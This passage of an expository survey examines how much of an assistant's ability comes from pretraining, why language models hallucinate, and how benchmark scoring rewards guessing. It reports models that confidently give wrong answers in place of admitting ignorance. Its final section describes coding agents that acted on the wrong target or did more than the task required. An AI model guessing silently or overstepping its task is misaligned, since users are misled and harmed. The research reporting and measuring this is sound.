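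Some abilities needed very few training examples. LIMA's training data contained no conversations, and it failed to do what the user asked in 15 of the 42 turns in ten test conversations. After the researchers added 30 conversations to the data, it failed in one of 46 turns. Thirty conversations can hardly teach a model how people refer back to earlier messages, so the model had presumably learned that in pretraining.

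LIMA also handled requests unlike those in its training data. When a tester asked it to order a large pizza from Domino's, it explained how to order on the company's website and said it could not place the order without the user's card details and address. But it was less dependable than commercial models. Zhou and colleagues checked 50 responses themselves and found that six did not meet the prompt's requirements.

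### Three examples in a prompt

If later training adds so little, a prompt might do the same job. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tested a prompt called URIAL, which contains general instructions for an assistant and three worked examples, about 670 words in total. OpenAI models scored the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and clarity. The base version of Llama 2 70B averaged 3.33 with a plain template and 4.74 with URIAL, slightly above the 4.67 of Meta's chat version. With Llama 2 7B, the chat version scored higher, at 4.47 compared with 4.33 for the base version with URIAL.

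Lin and colleagues also compared responses written by tuned models with the tokens the base model would have chosen at each point. On average, the base model's first choice matched the tuned model's token 77.7 percent of the time, and the tuned model's token was among the base model's top three choices 92.2 percent of the time. The tokens that differed most were words such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", while the words that conveyed facts usually stayed the same.

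This comparison understates the effect of tuning because the base model was given the tuned model's preceding words at each step. Suppose a user asks to cancel a meeting with Sam, and one tuned model replies "Done" while another begins "Which Sam". Given the first word, a base model might predict nearly every later word of either reply, but that first word determines whether the assistant cancels a meeting or asks which Sam the user means.

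URIAL also did less well on MT-Bench, a standard test of two-part conversations scored out of 10. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, had access to the base version of GPT-4 and obtained these scores:

| Model | First message | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model with URIAL | 7.96 | 5.04 |
| Tuned GPT-4 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

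The follow-up scores were low partly because URIAL's examples contain only single exchanges. Adding two-part examples raised the follow-up score of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 7.73 for the tuned version. Some of URIAL's success came from the settings that control how a model picks each token. With the right settings, the base version of Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on the first message with no examples at all, and 7.00 with URIAL.

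### Training on answers alone

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) deleted the instructions from LIMA's training data and trained Llama 2 7B on the 1,030 responses that remained. An AI judge compared this model with a copy trained on both the instructions and the responses. The response-only model won 43.3 percent of the comparisons, where 50 percent would mean the two were equally good. The base model, which had neither kind of training, won 2.4 percent against the same copy.

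Their explanation is that a base model can already match responses to instructions, but gives an even higher probability to text that isn't a response. They found that the base version of Llama 2 7B gave the right response a higher probability than a response to some other instruction 80.4 percent of the time, compared with 77.4 percent for the instruction-tuned version. Training on responses makes all responses more likely, and the model's existing ranking then favours the right one.

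Suppose, with invented figures, that a user asks a question and this training multiplies the odds of every answer, relative to another question, by 1,000:

| What the model writes next | Base model | After training on responses |
|---|---|---|
| Another question | 97% | 3% |
| The right answer | 2.9% | 94% |
| An answer to a different question | 0.1% | 3% |

Even very narrow training had some of this effect. A copy of Llama 2 7B trained only to write poems from their titles won 22.9 percent of comparisons with the instruction-tuned version, and gave an ordinary prose answer when asked how the US states got their names. Training on chess games didn't help, because the model answered almost everything with chess moves.

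Hewitt and colleagues point out that a weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95 percent of moves, and that finding and correcting the other 5 percent could still be very complicated. To test whether the difference between a base model and an assistant was that complicated, they wrote three rules by hand. The rules made the model more likely to stop as its response got longer, made it less likely to repeat words, and changed the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. With these rules, the base model won 24.4 percent of comparisons.

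These results would be less surprising if the pretraining data had included instructions and responses, as is increasingly common. Hewitt and colleagues therefore repeated the main experiment with OLMo 7B, whose developers had not deliberately included such data, and the response-only version had a win rate of 43.7 percent.

The ranking test is easy, however. It shows that a base model can usually tell a recipe from a poem when the user wants a recipe, but not that it can choose between two plausible readings of the same request, such as fixing one typo or both.

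### More examples keep helping

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, called the hypothesis an oversimplification at best. They tuned Llama and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples and found that the score P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

The constant b depends on the model and task, and each doubling of the data multiplies the score by 2^(1/b). If b were 10, a doubling would raise a score of 30 to about 32. No score can follow this curve forever, since scores can't exceed 100 percent. The pattern held for mathematics, programming and questions that take several steps to answer. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, also rose, but less predictably.

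Llama 3 8B made most of its formatting gains in the first 100 examples, but its reasoning errors kept falling as the researchers added more, so the improvement was not mainly in style.

They also showed that judges' preferences can be misleading. They tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The first copy solved 14.7 percent of new problems and the second 46.5 percent. Yet GPT-4o, given the same instructions as LIMA's judges, preferred the first copy's answers 84.4 percent of the time and the second copy's 0.24 percent. It apparently favored chatty answers over terse ones even when the chatty ones were wrong.

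Most of the evidence from LIMA, URIAL and the response-only models also comes from judges' preferences or ratings. It shows that a few examples can make a model sound like an assistant, but it is much weaker evidence that the model understood the request.

On the other hand, Raghavendra and colleagues found that models that were better at a task before tuning stayed ahead as the amount of tuning data grew. Tuning added to what the models had learned in pretraining but didn't make up for a weaker start.

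### Two tests of implied meaning

Ruis and colleagues tested more directly whether a model can tell what a speaker means. They used 600 exchanges in which the answer implies yes or no, such as answering a party invitation with "I have to work". A model passed an item if it gave a higher probability to the text with the correct ending, here "which means no", than to the same text with the opposite ending, "which means yes". Probabilities were not available for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the researchers checked whether the model wrote "yes" or "no". Guessing would score 50 percent.

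| Model | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, base | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| Cohere 52B, base | 58.5% | 65.1% |
| Flan-T5 11B, tuned with shared instructions for each dataset | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| Cohere Command 52B, tuned with an instruction for each example | 60.2% | 75.4% |
| text-davinci-001, tuned with an instruction for each example | 72.3% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4 | 81.8% | 82.0% |

People averaged 86.2 percent. The researchers concluded that pretraining alone had not yet produced this kind of understanding, and they attributed the improvement to tuning with a separate instruction for each example.

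The two Cohere models are the best evidence for this because they differ only in that tuning. Without examples in the prompt, they scored about the same. With one example, the tuned model reached 72.8 percent and the base model 63.0 percent. Examples with random labels worked just as well for the tuned model, so the examples must have helped mainly by showing it the answer format. The tuned model could already interpret many of these exchanges, even though its score without examples didn't reflect this. A base model's test score can similarly fail to reflect its abilities.

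The other tuned models' scores are harder to interpret because OpenAI had not published how it trained them. The scores could reflect preference feedback, size or better pretraining as well as instruction tuning.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, reached a more favourable conclusion about base models. In one item of their test, a colleague leaving work on a Friday asks, "Are you going to the gym?" One reply is that the speaker has been slacking off and needs to catch up, and another is "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both mean yes. The model has to explain what the speaker means by one reply and why they might choose it over the other, and GPT-4.1 marks the explanation out of 10. Among the 22 models tested, base models with 7 or 8 billion weights averaged about 6, and preference-tuned models generally scored 8 or more.

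A score of 6 out of 10 for a written explanation is not equivalent to 60 percent on the yes-or-no test. Guessing on that test yields 50 percent on average and people score 86 percent, so GPT-3's 57.7 percent is only about a fifth of the way from chance to human performance. Written explanations have no comparable chance score, and a vague one can earn some marks. Yu and colleagues also used the URIAL prompt throughout, which gave the base models some help in acting as assistants.

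The models were also newer. When Yu and colleagues gave recent base models the yes-or-no test without examples, OLMo-2 7B scored 71.7 percent, about the same as text-davinci-001, and OLMo-2 32B scored 75.5 percent. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights scored 63.8 percent, well above GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Ruis and colleagues had calculated that a base model like GPT-3 would need about 642 billion weights to match people if the trend with size continued. Yu and colleagues credit the improvement largely to more and better training text.

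This is the strongest evidence in either study that the ability comes from pretraining, since the test was the same and no AI judge was involved. But the 600 exchanges had been public for some time, so the newer models' training data may have included them. It may also have included instructions and responses.

The choice of judge may have widened the gap between the base and tuned models. GPT-4o wrote the reference explanations, and three people with some training in the subject checked them and kept 650 out of 1,298. GPT-4.1 compared each model's explanation with the reference. A base model that understood the joke about Fridays but explained it clumsily could score lower than a tuned model that writes more like GPT-4o. Human ratings of a sample agreed fairly well with GPT-4.1's, so the gap is probably not due only to using GPT-4.1 as the judge. People may also mark down clumsy explanations,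 though, so the rise from 6 to 8 probably reflects both better understanding and better explaining.

Instruction tuning did not always help in this test. The base version of OLMo-2 32B beat the instruction-tuned version in 56.7 percent of direct comparisons, but lost to the preference-tuned version in 85.8 percent.

Later training can improve the interpretation itself, at least in small models. In *Understand the Implication*, Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 to 2 billion weights to explain an indirect answer before labelling it yes or no. The models learned from correct explanations written by GPT-4o mini. They were about 11 percentage points more accurate than models trained on the labels alone, and they also did better on other kinds of unstated meaning that the training had not covered.

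A better prompt can produce gains of similar size. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) put a summary of Grice's theory in the prompt and told models to reason from it. This raised accuracy by up to 9.6 percentage points over ordinary prompts on questions about irony, indirect requests and other implied meanings. The models' weights did not change, so their lower scores with ordinary prompts understated what they could do.

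### The length of the shortest program

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "superficial", which the original hypothesis never defined precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed measuring how much information someone has to add to a model to reach a given score:

C(T, δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score of P on T, using θ, is at least δ }

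T is the task, δ is the target score and θ is the model's weights. P is a program that can use those weights, which don't count towards its length, and len(P) is its length in bits. The task complexity C is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available.

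The program might contain a prompt, training examples or a set of changes to the weights. The researchers used the model to compress the text of prompts and examples. A token to which the model gives probability p then takes up about −log₂ p bits, so highly probable tokens take up very little space. With a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, Olmo3 32B solved 72.2 percent of a set of school mathematics problems. Without such a program, none of the three pretrained models in the study solved more than 29.6 percent.

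They tested instruction following with IFEval. Starting from a version of Olmo3 7B with random weights, they could reach at most 26.6 percent, and even that may be because poor text can pass checks such as using no commas. Starting from the pretrained model, they reached 68.5 percent, but this took a program of about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes. After the developers' later training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits, or just over a kilobyte, made little difference to the score. Later training had therefore made good performance on this test reachable with a program about 2,500 times shorter.

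Some of that reduction may come from practice for the test, because the developers included IFEval training data in the later training. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, later training also raised the best score the researchers could reach from 49.6 to 70.5 percent. This is evidence against the strongest form of the hypothesis, but it is not decisive, because no procedure can find the shortest program in general. The measured lengths are therefore only upper limits, and a better program might have achieved a higher score with the pretrained model.

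The definition also helps explain why more examples keep improving results. A short program may bring a model close to its best score, but the last few points take far more information. A 151-kilobyte program raised Olmo3 32B to 78.4 percent on the mathematics problems, and much longer programs barely improved on that.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) had used a narrower definition, under which knowledge is superficial only if retraining a model's final layer is enough for the model to use it. Mathematical reasoning is not superficial by that standard. Vergara-Browne and colleagues saw no reason for this restriction, and found that retraining the final layer produced programs that were neither short nor accurate.

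IFEval measures literal compliance, so these results are weak evidence of how much information it takes to make a model infer users' unstated wishes. A short program can also make a large difference to users. If a base model could follow any of a million policies for unclear requests, 20 bits would be enough to pick one, and that choice could determine whether the assistant asks which Sam the user means or cancels the wrong meeting.

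### Supplying an ability and making it dependable

The evidence suggests that pretraining supplies most of what a model needs to work out what people mean, and that later training makes the model much more likely to use it when someone makes a request. Later training can also improve the model's interpretations, but by how much is uncertain, because studies that compare training stages rarely hold everything else equal. When these studies rely on judges, the judges can also mistake better writing for better understanding.

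*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates making a behaviour the model can already produce more reliable from extending the range of behaviours it can produce. Either change could raise a model's score. If a base model interprets a certain kind of request correctly one time in ten and the tuned model does so nine times in ten, the tuned model may have learned nothing new about what people mean, even though users would find only the tuned model usable.

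The balance between pretraining and later training also depends on the base model. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a model whose pretraining included only error-free solutions to mathematics problems. It had not learned to correct its own mistakes, and teaching it to do so afterwards took about as much training as pretraining had. *Primitives and Paths* (2026), by contrast, cites experiments in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills they had used only separately.

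Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and reasoning, but the same may well be true of interpreting requests. A model pretrained on many conversations in which people ask clarifying questions such as "Which Sam?" probably needs little further training to produce similar questions. If its pretraining text rarely showed anyone checking what a vague request meant, further training on a thousand good examples might change the style of its responses without making it much better at identifying when clarification is needed.

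## How errors became harder to notice

SHRDLU stopped at words missing from its vocabulary, but a language model has no such check. It may still produce a response such as "I don't know", but only if its training has made that response likely enough.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation. ChatGPT named a 2002 thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, DeepSeek one from Harvard in 2005, and Llama one from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2007. None gave the right title or year. Researchers call plausible false statements like these hallucinations. Each answer looks like a real catalogue entry, so a user would have to check it to find the error.

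A system can get better overall while failing silently more often. Suppose an old assistant carries out 60 of every 100 requests correctly, rejects 35, and gets 5 wrong without reporting an error. Its replacement carries out 90 correctly, rejects 2, and gets 8 wrong without reporting an error. Total failures have fallen from 40 to 10, but silent failures have risen from 5 to 8. With either system, about 8 percent of the requests that appear to succeed have failed, but users of the new one see so few rejections that they may stop checking.

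### Silent failures in older systems

Some old programs failed without making it obvious. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA looked for a keyword in the user's sentence, swapped words such as "I" and "you", and put part of the sentence into a template. When it detected no keyword, it printed a stock phrase such as "Please go on", which hid the failure from the user. The phrase seemed natural because ELIZA played a psychotherapist, who can say it after almost anything. But ELIZA supplied no facts to rely on, and its replies often exposed its lack of understanding within a few exchanges.

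Voice assistants could do more harm, because a speech recogniser picks the most probable words for the sounds it receives, even if nobody said them. In 2018 an Amazon Echo in Portland, Oregon, recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of their contacts. Amazon said the device had misheard parts of the conversation as its wake word, an order to send a message, the contact's name and a confirmation. The device found a match at every step, so it had no error to report. The couple found out when the contact phoned them.

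Systems that sorted requests into a list of intents had a similar weakness. *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?* (Bolshinsky, Kupiec and colleagues, 2025) notes that a misclassified intent is likely to lead to an inappropriate reply, because the later steps use the classification without checking it. If a customer writes "I didn't mean to cancel my order" and the classifier chooses "cancel order", the later steps may cancel the order even though they are working correctly.

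A system can alert users to a failure only if one of its steps can find no result and report that. Hand-written grammars have such a step, while speech recognisers and most classifiers choose the best option available. Language models also lack this step, and they write well about nearly any subject, so their errors can occur anywhere and look like expert answers.

### Old and new assistants side by side

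Bolshinsky and colleagues compared two designs for customer-service assistants on two public datasets. One identified the customer's intent before writing a reply, and the other wrote the reply directly. The researchers report that the first design was easier to control and inspect, while the second handled ambiguous and incomplete requests surprisingly well. Both designs used language models, so the comparison gives little evidence of how either would perform against a rule-based assistant.

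Two earlier studies that they review, both from 2023, come closer. In one, a GPT-4 system with no training on the subject wrote replies that people often found more helpful and natural than those of a fully trained conventional system. In the other, Vojtěch Hudeček and Ondřej Dušek found that language models often completed conversations successfully but were worse than specialised systems at keeping track of details. The models sometimes mixed up dates or names when a conversation mentioned several.

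A specialised booking system stores the date in a labelled field, and if that field is empty, it can't make the booking and prompts the customer for a date. A language model that confuses the arrival date with the departure date still has a date to use, so the customer may see only a polite confirmation.

Home assistants went through this change in 2025 and 2026. Amazon began moving Alexa to language models with Alexa+, and Google began replacing the assistant in its home speakers with Gemini. People could speak more loosely and give several commands in one sentence. But some early reviewers complained that simple commands, such as switching on a light or running a saved routine, had become less dependable. Their complaints were based on individual experience, not measured error rates.

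The complaints have a plausible technical explanation. The old Alexa matched a familiar phrase to a command that a programmer had written, so the same recognised words normally produced the same action. A language model usually has to choose a function and fill in its details. Asked about tomorrow's weather in Boston, it might write a call to `get_weather` with the city and the date. This lets it handle phrasings that no programmer foresaw, but it can also choose the wrong function or device for a command that used to work reliably.

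### Fewer refusals, more wrong answers

The best-known study of this change covers models released between 2020 and 2023. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature*, tested ten of OpenAI's GPT models, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve BLOOM models from the BigScience project. The questions were of five kinds:

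- adding two numbers of up to 100 digits
- unscrambling a word
- naming the largest city within a given distance of another
- answering multiple-choice science questions
- transforming information, such as shortening the talks in an agenda and moving everything else up.

The researchers worded each question in 15 ways and collected about 4.2 million responses. A program sorted these into correct, incorrect and avoidant. An avoidant response might be a refusal, an explanation of why the model couldn't answer, or text that didn't answer the question. The researchers also asked people how hard they expected the questions to be, and used the results to place every question on a difficulty scale from 0 to 100.

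Later models gave more correct answers. But models trained to follow instructions avoided far fewer questions than base models, and wrong answers made up much of the difference. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question. Nine of the LLaMA and BLOOM models came in two versions, one with only pretraining and one with later training too. These pairs are the best evidence that later training contributed to the change, since both versions had the same pretraining.

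Much of the base models' avoidance consisted of text that nobody could interpret as an answer, rather than admissions of ignorance, as one would expect from models that only continue text. The trained models more often explained that they didn't know, but avoidance still fell overall. Users lost a visible sign of failure, because an irrelevant continuation is much easier to spot than an answer that names the wrong city.

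The errors were also hard to predict. Unlike a person, a model that could add 50-digit numbers might fail to add 3,913 and 92, or get it right only when the user typed the sum with a plus sign. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. Zhou and colleagues generally found no level of difficulty at which errors were improbable, although GPT-4 was almost perfect on the easier science questions. Avoidance rarely rose as questions got harder, so it didn't show users where the models were most likely to be wrong.

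In a separate experiment, people marked models' responses as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They often accepted wrong answers. They could recognise difficult questions but didn't reject more of the answers to them. They reliably caught errors only in easy additions and in a wider range of word puzzles, which are easy to check by comparing the proposed word with the given letters. Most participants were not experts, so specialists might have noticed more of the errors in science.

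These results are now mainly of historical interest. The study left out models that reason at length before answering or use tools, and a model that can run code can easily add long numbers. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues also collected dozens of similar failures from newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These hand-picked examples show that the problems still occurred in 2024, but not how common they were.

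### Why pretraining leads to false statements

Kalai and colleagues argue that some of these errors would occur even if every sentence in the training text were true. For example, a model can learn Einstein's birthday because many texts mention it, but nothing about a stranger's name predicts theirs. If the training text never gives the date, the model can at best spread its probability across the whole year, and any date it writes will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Writing "I don't know" would not lower its loss, because in ordinary text a date usually follows the words "was born on".

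A method devised by Alan Turing estimates how often this happens. The share of a sample that appears only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, then about 20 percent of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will be new to the model. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthday facts.

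They also proved a more general result by treating the model as a test of whether a statement is true. The test uses a mixture, half of it true statements drawn from the training distribution and half false ones picked at random. It accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. The test can go wrong in two ways:

1. It accepts a false statement. The model then gives that statement more than its even share of probability, and will sometimes write it.
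2. It rejects a true statement. Suppose the rejected statements make up a tenth of the training text. A calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often things occur, must then also devote about a tenth of its output to statements with such low probabilities. Nearly all of that output will be false, because there are so many more false statements than true ones.

Adding up the two kinds of mistake gives:

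share of false output ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of possible true statements, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated at the test's cut-off. If both correction terms are close to zero and the model misjudges 10 percent of the mixture, at least 20 percent of its output will be false.

Pretraining tends to keep the calibration error δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. The base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but reinforcement learning made it less so.

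Other errors occur because the model is the wrong kind for the task. A model that uses only the two preceding words, like the one IBM tested on scrambled sentences, has the same input, "out of", for both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". If it has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong at least half the time. Transformers removed that limit but have others. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "two" or "three" in ten separate trials, probably in part because it processes the word as a few multi-letter tokens. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and found one D.

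Better models can fix errors of that kind, but a model can't work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning. It would have to look the date up or answer "I don't know", and the proof rules out neither. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it answered "I don't know" to everything else. Their result applies to models that imitate the training text well, and later training can move a model away from imitation.

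### Scoring that rewards guessing

Models still guess confidently after later training, which Kalai and colleagues blame on the tests developers compete on. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores higher on average than saying "I don't know" whenever the model has any chance of being right. With a 20 percent chance, for example, a guess earns an average of 0.2 points.

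A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If the chance of being right is p and an error costs k points, a guess earns on average:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k

At 20 percent confidence with a penalty of 3, this is 0.2 − 2.4, an average loss of 2.2 points. The table gives the average for other cases, and a refusal always scores zero:

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
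|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 | −7.0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

To make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of t, a tester sets the penalty at t/(1 − t). A threshold of 50 percent requires a penalty of 1, 75 percent a penalty of 3, and 90 percent a penalty of 9. (The paper gives 2 for the 75 percent threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

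The air-travel tests had encouraged guessing in the same way from 1993, when they stopped penalizing wrong answers more than refusals. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing made-up facts. Right-or-wrong scoring also gives no credit for asking the user what they meant. Raters' preference for confident answers further encourages models to guess.

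The researchers propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75 percent confident. A model can then adjust to each threshold. When the instructions omit the penalty, the scoring rule determines whether a cautious or a bold model does better. The researchers want to change the main tests rather than add special ones for hallucination, because a model that admits uncertainty would still score lower on all the other tests than one that guesses.

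The argument shows that guessing is the best way to get a high score on these tests, but not how much of models' guessing comes from developers' pursuit of high scores. The paper reports no experiment in which changing the scoring changed a model's behaviour. Penalties for wrong answers also suit some tasks better than others. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) agrees that scoring without penalties encourages models and their developers to attempt every question, but points out that an attempt that might fail can still be useful in programming, whereas a made-up fact never is.

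Another approach is to check the model's answer after it is produced. *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (Moros-Daval, 2025) describes a program that estimates the model's confidence, either from its responses alone or from its internal probabilities, and replaces any answer below a chosen threshold, such as 80 percent, with "I don't know". This restores something like the old parser's failed match, but it works only as well as the confidence estimate, because a wrong answer that scores 95 percent still gets through.

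Moros-Daval, who also worked on the *Nature* study, wants such checks to account for how hard people find a question. A check tuned only for overall accuracy might let through errors on easy questions, where users least expect them.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis built a test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, that subtracts points for wrong answers. It covers subjects such as law, health, business and software. When the firm introduced the test in November 2025, all but three of the models it tried were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

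The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Correct answers don't count, so the rate shows how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give the right answer. Zhou and colleagues had used nearly the same measure, dividing wrong answers by all wrong and avoidant ones. The figures for the two OpenAI models below come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and those for the other three from the firm's October results, which accompanied Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026):

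| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

Guessing is not an unavoidable result of how language models work, since these models all went through pretraining and later training. Models also do not stop guessing as they learn more. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest rate in the table, yet Artificial Analysis found that only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the questions correctly.

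Google's models show how quickly the rate can change. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, had a rate of 88 percent. Its successor's rate was 38 points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Gemini 4 Argon's is now 4 percent, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's higher overall score to the reduction. In October 2026, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so the earlier and later rates aren't strictly comparable, but that change is unlikely to explain a fall of 84 points.

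A low rate is not the same as a high level of knowledge, because a model could reach zero by refusing every question. The firm's net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, takes both into account. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. Combined with the hallucination rates, these scores imply roughly the following results for every 100 questions:

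| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly answered or not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 |

The rows don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding. Claude Opus 5.5 gets about seven more questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon, and about 13 more wrong. About one in five of its full answers is wrong, compared with about one in fourteen for Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Opus 5.5 would score higher on a test without penalties, but Gemini 4 Carbon would score higher if more than about half a point were deducted for each error. Someone who can easily check every answer might prefer Claude Opus 5.5, while someone who can't would probably be better off with Gemini 4 Carbon.

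Developers also publish their own hallucination rates, which can look very different. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave a rate of 4.2 percent when it announced GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2 percent within hours. OpenAI also lowered the figure for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2 to 9.4 percent. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the models' performance.

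Error rates of 2 percent and 59 percent can both be correct if they cover different questions or are calculated differently. For example, a model that answers 97 percent of everyday questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59 percent of the rest gives wrong answers to fewer than 2 percent of all the questions. Its user rarely sees an error and gets little warning when the model can't answer the next question.

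## Guessing when the request leaves information out

A model that doesn't know a stranger's birthday could look it up, but no reference work lists which Sam a user means. If the user's calendar, saved notes and earlier messages don't show which Sam it is, only the user can tell the model.

### The most a model can get right

Suppose many users each have two colleagues called Sam, Sam Okoro and Sam Reyes, and send an assistant the same words in the same context. Seventy percent of them mean Okoro and 30 percent mean Reyes. The assistant receives identical input from everyone, so it can't treat the two groups differently. If it chooses Okoro with probability q, the share of users for whom it is right is:

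0.7q + 0.3(1 − q)

The assistant is right most often when it always chooses Okoro (q = 1), which is correct for 70 percent of users. If it chose Okoro 70 percent of the time, to match how often users mean him, it would be right for only 58 percent.

In general, no model's guesses at a request can be right more often than its most likely intent occurs:

highest accuracy = max P(intent | words, context)

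A larger model may estimate these probabilities better and so get closer to the limit, but only more information can raise the limit itself. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) makes a similar point by distinguishing underspecification from ambiguity. Ambiguity is a property of the language, while underspecification also depends on the context, so a request that is underspecified in one context may be complete in another. If a larger model finds a clue in the calendar that a smaller one overlooks, the request was not underspecified to begin with.

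### When a question is worth its cost

An assistant that asked about everything would be right more often, but it would be very annoying. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists three drawbacks of asking a question: it interrupts the user, it delays the work until they reply, and too many questions erode their trust. An ideal assistant asks when the expected benefit of the answer outweighs these drawbacks.

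If p is the probability of the most likely intent, L is the cost of acting on the wrong one and c is the cost of a question, the assistant should ask when:

(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose a question costs the user one minute. Cancelling the wrong meeting and notifying everyone costs 30 minutes of apologies and rescheduling, or two minutes if the notices wait in an outbox and the user catches the mistake in time. The rule then gives different answers in different situations:

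| Situation | Chance of a mistake | Cost of a mistake | Expected loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okoro or Reyes, notices sent at once | 30% | 30 minutes | 9 minutes | Ask |
| Colleague or cousin, at forty to one | 2.4% | 30 minutes | 0.7 minutes | Go ahead |
| Okoro or Reyes, notices held and mistake caught | 30% | 2 minutes | 0.6 minutes | Go ahead |

When a mistake costs 30 minutes, a question is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is more than one in thirty.

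This version of the rule assumes that the user's reply removes the whole expected loss. More generally, a question is worth only as much as it reduces that loss. If Okoro and Reyes are both coming to the same meeting and the user has no other meeting with either, asking which Sam the user means is worth nothing, however uncertain the assistant is. The rule also needs a reliable estimate of p. An assistant that is 99 percent sure the user means Okoro, when 30 percent of users mean Reyes, will calculate an expected loss of 0.3 minutes and go ahead without asking.

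### Coding agents that act on the wrong target

Misreadings do more harm when a model works as an agent, using tools to carry out a task over many steps. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* with UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 families of tasks in running and maintaining software, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a server. They based each family on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour.

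Within a family, the simulated environment and the correct action stay the same and only the instruction changes. It varies along three axes:

- Intent clarity has four levels, from a fully stated action to a vague one.
- Target certainty also has four levels, from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- Blast radius, meaning how far the damage from a mistake could spread, has two levels. The instruction places the task either on a contained system or on a shared one where a mistake affects other people.

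This makes 32 instructions per family and 2,208 in total. The researchers ran them on five pairings of a model with a harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. The agents could act without asking permission. A program then compared the environment before and after each run to see whether the agent had changed the wrong object or done more than the task needed. Ji and colleagues count either as crossing a boundary.

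Agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which they acted, depending on the pairing. As a share of all runs, including those in which the agent stopped or asked a question, the figure was 27.0 to 46.3 percent. The next table gives the share of runs with an action in which the agent did the right thing and nothing more:

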